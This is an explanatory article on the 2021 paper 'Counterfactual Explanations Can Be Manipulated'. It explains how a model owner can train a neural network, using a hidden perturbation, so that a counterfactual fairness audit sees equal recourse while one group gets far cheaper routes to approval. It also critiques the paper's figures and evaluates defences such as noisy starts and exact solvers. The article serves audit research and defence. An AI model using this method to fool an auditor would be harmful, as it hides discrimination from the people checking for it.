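# "Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated": Hiding Unequal Recourse from a Fairness Audit

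## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how can it test a model for fairness?

A counterfactual explanation tells a person rejected by an automated system what would have had to be different for them to be accepted. In the usual example, a bank's model rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank explains that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed explaining automated decisions this way under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works, and the applicant doesn't have to understand it. The applicant learns one fact about the model's behaviour and can act on it or dispute it.

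Auditors can also use the same statements to test a model for fairness. If the women a model rejects must typically change far more to be accepted than the men it rejects, something is wrong, even if the model rejects both at the same rate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a model's owner can train it to pass this kind of check while still giving one group much easier routes to acceptance. The trick depends on what the check measures and how software computes it, so those come first.

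The model f receives a list of numbers, x, for each applicant: income, savings, age and length of the loan. It turns the list into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means acceptance. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the list, close to the original, that the model would accept. Recourse is the set of changes that turns the original list into the accepted one, here £15,000 more income. Recourse cost is the distance between the two lists, a rough stand-in for effort. Slack and colleagues call their own distance function ad hoc, and say that this is general practice because the real cost of such changes is hard to compute.

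### The objective and the distance

A model will usually accept many changed versions of an applicant, most of them useless as advice (double your income, clear every debt). The version worth reporting is the nearest one. Wachter and colleagues look for it by minimising a single quantity, which in the notation of the 2021 paper is

G(x, x_cf) = λ · (f(x_cf) − 1)² + d(x, x_cf)

The applicant's real data, x, stay fixed, while the software varies the candidate counterfactual, x_cf. The first term squares the amount by which the candidate's score falls short of 1, so a score of 0.3 gives 0.49 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.01. The second term, d, is the candidate's distance from the applicant's real data. It is zero if nothing changes and grows with every change, which limits how much the software changes the data to raise the score.

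The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If λ is too small, G is lowest when the candidate barely moves, and the applicant stays rejected. Slack and colleagues therefore start with λ = 1 and double it until the search returns a candidate that scores above 0.5. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), describes this kind of objective as a relaxed version of the real problem, which is to find the nearest point that the model accepts. The relaxed version replaces the strict requirement that the model accept the point with a penalty that an optimiser can minimise.

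For d, Wachter and colleagues take the absolute change in each feature, divide it by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), and add up the results. A sum of absolute changes is called Manhattan distance, because it measures distance along a street grid rather than straight across it. The MAD measures how much a feature normally varies. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £24,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £75,000. The median is £30,000, and the distances from it are £10,000, £6,000, £0, £10,000 and £45,000. The median of those distances, £10,000, is the MAD, and it would be the same if the top earner made £1 million. For the applicant who needs £15,000 more, d is therefore 15,000 / 10,000 = 1.5.

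Without such scaling, the search can propose absurd changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes that would bring particular students up to the average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, because it treated a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point. With the MAD-weighted distance, it left the grade average unchanged and proposed an exam score of 34.9. As in this example, Manhattan distance also tends to produce counterfactuals that change few features, which are easier to explain to people.

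### Finding the nearest accepted point

To minimise G, the software starts from a candidate, finds the small change that lowers G fastest, makes it, and repeats until no small change helps. Slack and colleagues call this hill-climbing, a common name for step-by-step improvement, although here the search lowers G rather than raising it. Their term covers both gradient descent, which uses the model's derivatives, and black-box optimisers, which only query its outputs.

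Such a search stops at whichever local minimum it reaches, meaning a point lower than those around it. The distance term alone has only one minimum, at x itself. But the first term contains f, and a neural network's score can rise and fall many times as the inputs change, so the sum can have several local minima of different depths.

For example, suppose a model uses one feature, the length of the loan. An applicant scores 0.3, and λ is 10, so G starts at 10 × 0.49 = 4.9. Lengthening the loan raises the score by 0.2 for each unit of distance. Shortening it first lowers the score, to 0.25 at a distance of 0.2, where G is about 5.8. Beyond that the score climbs steeply and reaches 0.9 at a distance of 0.5, where G is only 0.6. Because shortening the loan makes G worse at first, a search that starts at the applicant's own data lengthens the loan instead. It stops at a distance of 2.25, where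 the score is 0.75 and G is about 2.9. The applicant is told of a change more than four times as large as necessary.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that an advantage of counterfactuals is that they are always truthful about the model, since they are direct outputs of it. This is also true in the invented case, because the model would accept the longer loan. But the applicant cannot tell whether a smaller change to the application would also have been accepted.

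Wachter and colleagues knew of the problem, so they ran the search several times from different random starting values and kept the best result. Slack and colleagues start at the person's own data unless they say otherwise, which they describe as common practice. This choice of starting point matters a good deal for what follows.

Slack and colleagues test four hill-climbing methods, all built on the same pattern. The first is Wachter and colleagues' method. A sparse variant replaces the MAD-weighted distance with an elastic net, the sum of the absolute changes and the squared changes, which helps to pick out a few features when there are many. The prototype method, from Van Looveren and Klaise's *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019), adds a term that pulls the candidate towards typical examples of the accepted class, so that the advice describes a plausible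 person. DiCE, from Mothilal and colleagues, returns several counterfactuals at once and favours ones that differ from one another. Slack and colleagues generate four and keep the closest.

For an exact search, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, write both the model and the distance as logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. The solver checks whether the model accepts any point within a given distance of x. Distances run from 0 to 1, so the first check uses 0.5. If the solver finds a point, the next check uses 0.25; if it proves that there is none, the next uses 0.75. Ten checks narrow the distance to the nearest accepted point to within a thousandth, with a proof that no accepted point lies closer than the lower end of the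 remaining interval. *CONFEX* (2025) uses mixed-integer programming, which encodes the model as linear constraints and also guarantees the nearest accepted point if one exists, whereas gradient methods may miss it or find nothing. Exact search takes more computing time, however. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note in *DASH* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

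### From one applicant to two groups

A single counterfactual can expose discrimination. In the law school example, Wachter and colleagues listed results for five students, two of them black. The nearest counterfactual for each black student included a change of race to white, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, they warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They also thought that large-scale statistics would generally uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

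The difference in recourse between groups is a group statistic computed from individual explanations. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, defined a person's recourse as the distance to the nearest point that the model accepts, averaged it over the rejected members of each group, and took the difference. They worried that a system could give one group "token recourse" while covertly discriminating. They imagine a lender that tells one rejected business owner to double their net worth, and tells another, from a different demographic group, to take a cheap course in money management. Both owners receive an explanation, but the first would find it much harder to act on.

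Slack and colleagues adapt this measure. They divide people into a protected group, meaning a historically disadvantaged one such as women or African-Americans, and a non-protected group, everyone else. Write A(x) for the counterfactual that an explanation algorithm A returns for person x. A model is recourse fair if

| average of d(x, A(x)) over rejected protected people − average of d(x, A(x)) over rejected non-protected people | ≤ τ

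The left-hand side is the recourse disparity, and τ is a tolerance whose value the definition leaves open.

Take a lender with four rejected applicants, a MAD of £10,000 for income and one of £2,000 for savings:

| Rejected applicant | Change that the search returns | Recourse cost |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | £15,000 more income | 1.5 |
| Second woman | £5,000 more income, £3,000 more savings | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |
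| First man | £10,000 more income | 1.0 |
| Second man | £4,000 more savings | 2.0 |

The women's average is 1.75 and the men's 1.5, so the disparity is 0.25. With τ = 0.5 the model passes.

Suppose the search stopped in a poor local minimum for the second man, and £1,000 more savings would have been enough. His true distance is 0.5, the men's average drops to 0.75, and the disparity is 1.0, so the same model fails the test. Gupta and colleagues' definition uses the true minimum distance, while the 2021 definition uses the distance A finds. The 2021 definition is the practical choice for an auditor with a neural network and a hill-climbing search, but its result depends on both the model and the algorithm.

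Even with a perfect search, the measure can miss unfair decisions because it covers only people whom the model rejects. A lender could reject 90% of women and 10% of men and still be recourse fair. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that recourse and the fairness of the decisions themselves are separate matters.

Researchers still use both the nearest-point definition and the group comparison. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) write that the definition "remains a popular choice" in research on the fairness of recourse, and one of their measures is the largest gap in average recourse cost between any two groups. Pal and colleagues start from the same minimum-distance problem and add limits on what a person can change. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) compares women and men across 4,142 candidate solutions and finds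 women worse off on every measure, though the gap in cost was small. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) compares groups by gender and race together, on partly synthetic loan data, and finds that non-white women received higher-cost and less plausible recommendations when the limits on what people could change varied with race. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) review a line of work that uses counterfactuals to audit models for discrimination.

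### The imagined audit

Slack and colleagues consider two parties, a model owner and an auditor. The owner trains and runs the model and has an incentive to favour the non-protected group. The auditor checks whether the model is recourse fair by running an existing explanation algorithm on the rejected members of both groups and comparing the average size of the changes each group would need to make to be accepted.

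The owner knows more than the auditor, having chosen the training objective and, in the paper's setting, also knowing which explanation algorithm the auditor will run. The paper acknowledges that an auditor might keep the algorithm private, but points out that auditing bodies often publish their tests so that everyone knows what compliance means, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does with its standard toxicity tests. The auditor knows who belongs to which group and can compute counterfactuals for them, but does not know what the owner trained the model to do.

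An owner who passes the audit can keep using a model that looks fair while giving the favoured, non-protected group an easier route to acceptance. While training the model, the owner finds a small fixed shift, called a perturbation (δ), and later adds it to non-protected people's data before running the search. From the shifted starting point, the same algorithm stops at a much nearer accepted point. The auditor starts each search from the data as recorded, and so finds only the more distant counterfactuals.

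## How can a model be trained to hide cheaper recourse for one group?

A model with one feature can show how a small shift changes where the search ends. Suppose a rejected man has the value 0, and the model accepts anyone at −5 or below or between 0.85 and 1.0. The score rises steadily to the left of 0, but to the right it dips first and climbs only near the accepted range. A search that starts at 0 therefore goes left and stops at −5, a change of 5.

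With δ = 0.9, the search starts inside the band, at a point the model already accepts. All it can do is reduce the distance to the man's real value, so it moves back towards that value and stops at 0.85, the edge of the band. His recourse cost is now 0.85, about 5.9 times lower than without δ. The auditor does not add δ, so if a rejected woman also has the value 0, the auditor measures a recourse cost of 5 for both and finds no disparity.

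The example assumes that the shifted search still measures distance from the man's real value, which Slack and colleagues do not specify. If it measures from the shifted value instead, the search stays at 0.9 and the recourse cost is 5.6 times lower, so the assumption makes little difference to the result.

Slack and colleagues show the same pattern in a loan model they trained. A man of 32 wants to borrow $1,243 over 24 months, and a woman of 34 wants to borrow $1,842 over 36 months. Starting from their recorded data, the search finds similar changes for both. One would have to be 2.2 years older and borrow $310 less. The other would have to be 2.5 years older, borrow $210 less and take two more months to repay. When the researchers add half a year to the man's age, the search finds that he only needs to borrow $15 less and take one more month to repay.

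### The training objective

The owner wants five things from training:

- The auditor's search, run on the recorded data, gives both groups the same average cost.
- The same search gives non-protected people a much lower cost once the owner adds δ to their data.
- δ is small.
- The model still predicts well.
- The model accepts x + δ itself, so that a search from there has no need to go far.

The two aims about recourse costs require running the search during training, which is slow and makes the gradient harder to compute. Slack and colleagues therefore train in two stages and leave the search out of the first. In that stage the owner adjusts δ and the model's weights, θ, together to minimise

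L(θ) + average of (f(x + δ) − 1)² + average of d(x, x + δ)

L is the usual classification loss, which falls as predictions improve, and the averages cover non-protected people with the unfavourable outcome. The squared term pushes the model to accept these people's shifted data, while the distance term keeps the shift small. A large δ could move people into a region that the model accepts anyway. Because δ has to be small, the model must learn to accept points close to the data of people it rejects.

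In the second stage the owner fixes δ and trains only the weights. Write C_pr and C_np for the average recourse costs of the protected and non-protected groups when the search starts from recorded data, and C_np+δ for the non-protected group's average cost when it starts from shifted data. The owner minimises

L(θ) + C_np+δ + (C_pr − C_np)²

subject to C_np+δ < C_pr. The squared term closes the gap that the auditor looks for, and C_np+δ lowers the hidden cost. The sentence that introduces this formula in the paper speaks of lower-cost counterfactuals "for the protected group". That is a slip, since the formula, the stated aims and the results all concern the non-protected group.

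The formula does not keep C_pr or C_np low, so training can close the gap either by making recourse easier for the protected group or by making it harder for everyone.

### A gradient through the search

To train the weights in the second stage, the owner has to know how a small change in each weight would change the counterfactual that the search returns. Slack and colleagues calculate this with implicit differentiation, which needs only the point where the search ends. Tracing every step of the search could also work, but it would require access to each explanation method's code.

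The method assumes that this end point is stationary, meaning that the slope of G with respect to the candidate is zero there. If a weight changes slightly, the slope at the old end point is no longer zero, and the end point has to move just far enough to make it zero again. This gives

∂A/∂θ = − [∂²G/∂x_cf²]⁻¹ · ∂²G/∂θ∂x_cf

The last factor is the slope that the change in weight creates at the old end point. The factor in brackets is the curvature of G. The higher the curvature, the less the point has to move to remove that slope.

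In a numerical example, the applicant is at 0, the score is θ · x_cf, λ = 4 and the distance is squared, so G = 4(θ · x_cf − 1)² + x_cf². With θ = 1, the minimum is at 0.8. The curvature there is 10 and the mixed derivative is 4.8, so the formula gives −4.8 / 10 = −0.48. Raising θ by 0.1 should therefore bring the counterfactual 0.048 closer to the applicant. Minimizing G again with θ = 1.1 puts the counterfactual at 0.753, which is 0.047 closer.

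With many features, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, with a row and a column for each feature. The owner has to invert this matrix, which is easy with the 99 features in the larger of the two main experiments.

Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016) give the general result in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*. Bi-level problems contain one optimisation inside another. Gould and colleagues trace the study of these problems to an economic model in which a market leader sets its output knowing how a follower will respond. Here, the model owner corresponds to the leader and the auditor's search to the follower.

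The attack doesn't always meet the conditions for their result. If the search stops before it reaches a stationary point, the gradient is only approximate. The result also assumes that the inner objective has first and second derivatives. Manhattan distance has no derivative where a feature stays unchanged, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so for Wachter and colleagues' method the formula is a heuristic, and the argument for using it is that training succeeded. Gould and colleagues also warn that when the inner problem has several minima, as this attack requires, care is needed to follow the same one from step to step. The formula describes how one minimum moves as the weights change, but not when the search is about to switch to a different one.

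### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues tested the attack mainly on two data sets. In Communities and Crime, each record describes a US community instead of a person, and the model predicts whether that community has violent crime. The protected group is communities that are more than half black, and the favourable outcome is a prediction of low risk. The search can change all 99 features. German Credit contains loan records, with women as the protected group and low credit risk as the favourable outcome. The search can change only the 7 numerical features out of 27.

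The grouping by sex in German Credit is doubtful. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version of the same 1,000 records, which date from 1973 to 1975. According to its documentation, the widely used version has severe coding errors. One variable combines sex and marital status and gives single men and non-single women the same code, so nobody can recover sex from it. The German Credit results still show what the attack does to two groups of records, but they provide little evidence about men and women.

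The models are neural networks with 4 layers of 200 units. The first stage of training took 5,000 steps on Communities and Crime and 1,000 on German Credit, and the second took 100 on each. Slack and colleagues selected the model with the smallest disparity on the training data, then took all their measurements on the fifth of the data they had held back. They also trained an ordinary model on the same data for comparison.

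Most of the manipulated models predict about as well as the ordinary ones. On Communities and Crime, the unmodified model is 81.2% accurate, and the four manipulated models range from 77.9% to 81.1%. On German Credit, the unmodified model is 71.1% accurate, and the manipulated models range from 69.0% to 72.0%. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), a short workshop version, reports that every Communities and Crime model is within 1% of the baseline. This contradicts the full paper, where the sparse variant lost 3.3 percentage points and the prototype method lost 2.0.

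The size of δ varies more. It is the sum of the shifts in all features, measured in standard deviations. On Communities and Crime it ranges from 0.46 to 1.73, which is tiny when spread over 99 features. On German Credit it is 0.09 for DiCE and Wachter's method, but 2.50 for Wachter's sparse variant and 2.21 for prototypes. Those last two average about a third of a standard deviation for each of the seven features, which is hard to call slight.

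The table gives the average recourse costs as printed. "Reduction" is the non-protected group's cost without δ divided by its cost with δ.

| Data and search method | Manipulated: protected | Manipulated: non-protected | Non-protected with δ | Reduction | Unmodified: protected | Unmodified: non-protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× | 22.70 | 19.11 |
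| Crime, sparse | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× | 30.75 | 27.33 |
| Crime, prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× | 23.05 | 19.21 |
| Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× | 36.31 | 11.90 |
| Credit, Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.8× | 5.38 | 3.89 |
| Credit, sparse | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.0× | 11.85 | 11.10 |
| Credit, prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 2.2× | 15.32 | 17.25 |
| Credit, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0× | 39.28 | 54.26 |

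The attack is by far the most effective against Wachter's method on Communities and Crime. An auditor would see almost no disparity between the two groups, with average recourse costs of 35.68 and 35.31, while the owner can find recourse for the non-protected group at a cost of 1.76. In the other cases, the attack reduces the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. Slack and colleagues suggest that Wachter's objective is easier to exploit because it is simpler, and that the larger number of features in Communities and Crime also helps the attack. Adding δ mostly makes little difference in the unmodified models, so the low-cost recourse comes from the training and not from the shift alone.

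Manipulation produced the equality in the first row by raising both groups' costs. The protected group's average cost rose 57% from 22.70 in the unmodified model, and the non-protected group's rose 85% from 19.11. A protected community that followed the advice from the auditor's search would have to change more than under the unmodified model, whose inequality was visible. The same happened with the sparse variant and DiCE on this data set, but not with prototypes. On German Credit, most costs fell.

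These higher costs also make the headline reduction look larger, because it is measured against a cost that the manipulation itself raised. Compared with the unmodified model, the non-protected group's hidden recourse on Communities and Crime is 10.9 times cheaper with Wachter's method, 2.3 times with prototypes, and only about 1.2 times with the sparse variant and DiCE. With those last two, the manipulation mainly let the owner hide an advantage that the group already had.

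Some of the German Credit entries are inconsistent. For prototypes, the costs of 10.51 and 13.98 differ by 3.47, but the printed disparity is 0.06. Dividing 13.98 by 4.69 gives a reduction of 3.0, not the printed 2.2. A non-protected cost of about 10.45 would make both printed results correct, so 13.98 is probably a misprint. If it is not, manipulation widened the gap on this data set instead of closing it. For Wachter's method, the disparity should be 0.57 (printed 0.75) and the reduction 1.6 (printed 1.8), and changing a single cost cannot correct both. Three of the four disparities for the unmodified German Credit models do not match their costs either. The Communities and Crime figures are consistent, apart from small rounding differences.

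The attack also worked on Adult, a data set of about 33,000 census records, where a model trained against DiCE reached a reduction of 2.13 times, with a δ of 1.49 and an accuracy of 80.4%. Training has to compute a counterfactual for every rejected person, but the computations can run in parallel. When the search on German Credit could also change categorical features, such as the purpose of the loan, the attack worked in three of four set-ups, with reductions of 1.5 to 2.3 times. In the fourth, which used prototypes and rounded the categorical parts of δ to 0 or 1, adding δ made recourse slightly harder.

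A counterfactual that requires only small changes is of little use if it describes an impossible person. Slack and colleagues checked for this by measuring the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real example with the favourable outcome, then dividing it by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour with the same outcome. They counted a counterfactual as an outlier if the ratio was above 1. The counterfactuals found with δ were outliers least often. The paper is inconsistent about those found without δ, which are more realistic than the unmodified model's according to the text but slightly less realistic according to the figure caption.

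### What does the unfairness consist in?

The man in the one-feature example does not need δ to use the easier route. The model accepts the value 0.85 regardless of how it was found, so he can move there from 0 once he knows about it. The woman has exactly the same data and could make the same move, so her only disadvantage is that nobody tells her about it.

The paper does not show whether protected people in the experiments are in her position, because it compares protected people without δ to non-protected people with it and reports no result for protected people with δ. The workshop version defines bias as a much lower cost for the non-protected group when the same search runs on both groups' recorded data. By that definition, the manipulated model in the first row of the table is not biased, because its costs for the two groups are 35.68 and 35.31. The factor of 20 appears only when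 the owner runs the search differently for one group.

Adding δ might lower the protected group's recourse costs just as much. Both groups would then have low-cost recourse, and the harm would lie entirely in telling only one of them about it. Alternatively, the model may have placed low-cost counterfactuals only near non-protected people, since the first stage of training raises the score at x + δ only for them and the two groups' data differ. The model itself would then favour one group, and the disparity would show up under Gupta and colleagues' definition, which uses the true minimum distance. The training objective has no term for protected people with δ added, so it does not determine which possibility is correct. Running the search again with δ added to the protected group's data would have largely settled the question.

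Telling only one group would still be a serious harm. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that any partial explanation gives the decision maker a new power to choose what to disclose. A lender could, for example, tell applicants how to get a loan at whatever interest rate earns the lender the most. Unequal information can also matter when everyone faces the same rule. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model groups of people who cannot see a decision rule and try to infer it from peers who applied before them. In their model, even a rule chosen to maximise welfare across the groups can leave some groups with lower true quality than they had at the start.

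However, the favoured group may gain less than its shorter distance to approval suggests, because distance does not measure the risk of overshooting. In the one-feature example, a man who aims for 0.85 and overshoots to 1.1 is rejected again. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* describes this risk for any model whose score does not rise steadily in the recommended direction, such as one that favours applicants with two to four years in their job but not those with five.

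If the harm does lie in disclosure, it resembles cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this as giving someone an explanation when the same procedure offers another that ranks higher by the chosen criterion. Whether the woman's explanation qualifies depends on what counts as the procedure. If it is a search from her recorded data, it produces only −5, and the owner has withheld nothing. If it includes the shifted searches that the owner runs for men, then 0.85 ranks higher and the owner has withheld it from her.

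## Do the proposed mitigations work, and can a better search close the gap?

Slack and colleagues tested three defences. An auditor can start the search somewhere other than the applicant's recorded data, or let it change fewer features. A regulator could also limit the size of the model. Each defence weakens the attack in at least some experiments, but none guarantees that the auditor finds the small change that would reverse the applicant's rejection. An exact search would find it if the model is small enough.

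### Starting the search somewhere else

Slack and colleagues tried three other starting points: the mean of the people the model accepts, a random point within the range of each feature, and the recorded data plus noise drawn for each feature from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracies differ between defences, and changing where a search starts cannot change the accuracy of a finished model, so they evidently trained a new manipulated model against each defence. This makes the test fair, because it assumes the model's owner knows which starting point the auditor will use.

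The table shows the cost reduction that remains, as printed. A value of 1 means that δ gives no advantage.

| Data and search method | Start at recorded data | Mean of accepted people | Random point | Recorded data plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Wachter | 20.1× | 16.9× | 4.3× | 1.2× |
| Crime, sparse | 2.3× | 1.15× | 7.43× | 1.04× |
| Crime, prototypes | 2.6× | 0.74× | 1.12× | 0.82× |
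| Crime, DiCE | 4.5× | – | 3.4× | – |
| Credit, Wachter | 1.8× | 1.34× | 1.07× | 1.38× |
| Credit, sparse | 2.0× | 1.31× | 0.70× | 1.26× |
| Credit, prototypes | 2.2× | 1.32× | 1.29× | 1.36× |
| Credit, DiCE | 2.0× | – | 1.70× | – |

Noise works best where the attack was strongest, probably because it is much larger than δ. A standard normal variable has an average absolute value of 0.80, so noise over 99 features has an expected Manhattan length of about 79, while δ measured only 0.36 in this test. The auditor's search and the owner's therefore start from nearly the same distribution of points.

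This can't be the whole explanation, because the cost reduction is still 16.9 when both searches start at the same point, the mean of the accepted people. In that case δ can only matter through the distance term, which suggests that the owner's search measures distance from the shifted data. Noise works better, plausibly because training can shape the route from one known starting point, but not from a different point every time. The random start fits this explanation, since it cuts the reduction to 4.3.

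The manipulated model trained against noise was 75.3% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the unmodified model, and Slack and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as a drawback of the defence. But the loss affects an owner who tries to beat the defence, since adding noise to an auditor's search does not change the accuracy of an honest model.

"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" also calls noise "consistently" the most effective of the three starting points. On Communities and Crime, noise is best for two of the three methods it was tested with. On German Credit, the random start is best for every method. Several of the German Credit ratios also disagree with the costs printed above them. With the sparse variant, costs of 3.24 without δ and 1.26 with it give a reduction of 2.57, not the printed 1.26, and 2.57 is worse than with no defence. The mean start should read 1.76 instead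 of 1.31, and the random start for Wachter's method should read 0.34 instead of 1.07. For DiCE, the printed disparity (21.43) and the non-protected cost with δ (3.00) are almost certainly swapped. When the ratios are recomputed, noise is the least effective starting point for all three methods on German Credit.

A ratio near 1 can also come from a search that works poorly for both groups. With prototypes and a random start on Communities and Crime, the reduction is only 1.12, but the average recourse costs are 525 for the protected group and 504 for the non-protected group. The same method found costs of about 22 when it started from the recorded data.

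### Fewer features and smaller models

For the second defence, Slack and colleagues reduced the number of features in the search on Communities and Crime from 99 to 59, removing ten at random each time. They trained new manipulated models at each step and averaged five runs. As the number of features fell, the models could no longer use δ to produce recourse that required only small changes, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Slack and colleagues recommend searching as few features as possible.

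The German Credit results suggest that this defence has limits, since the attack still roughly halved recourse costs there with only seven features. If applicants can in fact change the 40 features that the auditor leaves out, the auditor will also miss any low-cost recourse that involves those features, while the owner can still search for it.

The third defence is a smaller model. Cutting the parameters to a quarter made the cost reduction substantially smaller, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. Adding parameters made the cost reduction about 1.5 times larger. The figure caption describes smaller models as "more effective at hiding their biases", but this is probably a mistake, because the discussion, the plotted curve and the advice to use compact models all indicate the opposite. The 72% is the accuracy of a manipulated model. Unlike added noise, a size limit would also constrain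 honest owners, and the paper does not report how much accuracy an honest model of that size would lose.

All these tests assume that the owner runs the same restricted search as the auditor, but starts from shifted data. A real owner can use any search method, and may not need to search at all. For any applicant where the trained model accepts x + δ itself, the owner already knows an accepted point very close to the applicant. The paper does not report how often the finished models accept x + δ, so a cost reduction of 1.2 under noise does not show that the low-cost recourse is gone.

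### What an exact search would find

An exact search removes the owner's advantage by definition. Write c(x) for the smallest distance from person x to any point that the model accepts. The counterfactual that the owner finds from shifted data, A(x + δ), is one of those accepted points, so

c(x) ≤ d(x, A(x + δ))

This holds for every non-protected person the model rejects, so it also holds for the group's average. If the auditor measures c(x), the cost reduction is the average of c(x) divided by the average of d(x, A(x + δ)). This ratio cannot exceed 1, no matter how the owner chose δ or trained the model.

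In the strongest result, Wachter's method on Communities and Crime, an exact search would have given the auditor an average recourse cost of at most 1.76 for the non-protected group, instead of 35.31. It would also have given the protected group's true average, which would have shown whether the unfairness lies in the model or only in what the owner tells people.

The guarantee holds only if the auditor and the owner measure distance in the same way and the auditor's search can change every feature that the owner's can. The solver also needs the model's weights, because it has to prove that no accepted point lies closer than the one it found. Querying the model normally cannot prove this, since a small accepted region might lie between the points queried. The weights must also belong to the model that actually makes the decisions.

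### How large a model can exact solvers handle?

Exact search is straightforward for linear models and hard for deep networks and large tree ensembles, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). In the largest test on networks here, Pal and colleagues ran a commercial mixed-integer solver on networks with 64 units per layer, using Manhattan distance and allowing 60 seconds per person on four processor threads. The solver proved that it had found the nearest counterfactual for 94.5% of people when the network had 2 layers, 46.8% when it had 4 and 31.5% when it had 8.

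The number of inputs also matters. With 8 layers, the solver found a valid counterfactual for 87% of people in a credit data set with 10 input columns, but for only 2% in Adult, which has 108 columns after encoding.

The network that Slack and colleagues attacked is much larger, with four layers of 200 units. With 99 inputs, it has roughly 140,000 parameters, whereas Pal and colleagues report that earlier scaling experiments with exact methods stopped at about 18,000. It also uses tanh, a smooth curve, between its layers. Mixed-integer linear solvers need a model built from straight pieces, such as a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *CONFEX* allows a smooth function in the last layer, where the encoding can leave it out, but tanh in the hidden layers requires an approximation or a harder, non-linear formulation. An owner trying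 to avoid an exact audit could therefore choose a large network with smooth units.

An auditor can take more than a minute per person, since a fairness audit might cover a few hundred rejected applicants and could run for days. But the problem is NP-hard, so extra time may not help much on a large network.

Finding the optimal counterfactual is much more feasible for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are common for tabular data such as loan records. A tree only checks whether a feature lies above or below certain thresholds, so everyone between the same thresholds gets the same score. This leaves a finite number of regions to search. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) tested solvers on ten data sets, including German Credit and Adult. With 100 trees of depth 5, their method and an earlier one each found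 a counterfactual and proved it optimal for more than 99% of people within a 15-minute limit. For one common type of ensemble, their method took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the data set. Solving took longer in their tests with larger ensembles, of up to 500 trees, and deeper trees, of up to depth 8.

Slack and colleagues left open whether their attack works on trees, because it trains the model using gradients, which trees do not have. Exact search is useful for trees even without an attacker. Khouna and colleagues note that approximate searches regularly return counterfactuals more than ten times as far away as the nearest one, and that these errors can affect people unequally, so that some get good advice while others are told to change more than they need to.

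A solver that runs out of time can still show that a model fails the audit. Some solvers return the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the minimum cost. The model fails if the protected group's average lower bound exceeds the non-protected group's average best cost by more than τ.

When exact search is infeasible, an auditor can still use a better approximate search. Pal and colleagues ran Wachter's method from ten starting points and compared its results with the proven optimum, which they had for 1,071 people. It came within 5% of the optimum for 77% of them, but for only 43% of those in the Adult dataset, and its worst result was 87 times the optimum. Their own search, DASH, follows up to 16 promising candidates at once. It came within 5% for 99% of people, its worst result was 1.15 times the optimum, and it typically took less than a tenth of a second.

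These figures come from ordinary models and from the cases the solver could finish, which are probably the easier ones. DASH gives no guarantee, and Pal and colleagues did not test it on a model trained to mislead it. An owner who knew the auditor used DASH could try to train a model against it, as Slack and colleagues did against four other methods.

### Stable costs do not mean stable advice

Exact search also limits how much recourse costs can differ between similar people. Leofante and Potyka (2023) show in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* that the minimum costs for two rejected people differ by no more than the distance between those people, because one person could first change their data to match the other's, then take the other's shortest route to acceptance. A small δ can therefore change the true minimum cost only slightly.

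The advice can still change completely between two similar people, even when the search works perfectly and nobody has manipulated the model. Suppose a model uses two features, rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and accepts everyone outside it. One person stands 0.01 to the right of the centre, and another stands 0.01 to the left. Both have a recourse cost of 0.99, but the nearest accepted point is at the far right of the circle for the first person and at the far left for the second. Their counterfactuals are therefore 2 apart, although the people themselves are only 0.02 apart.

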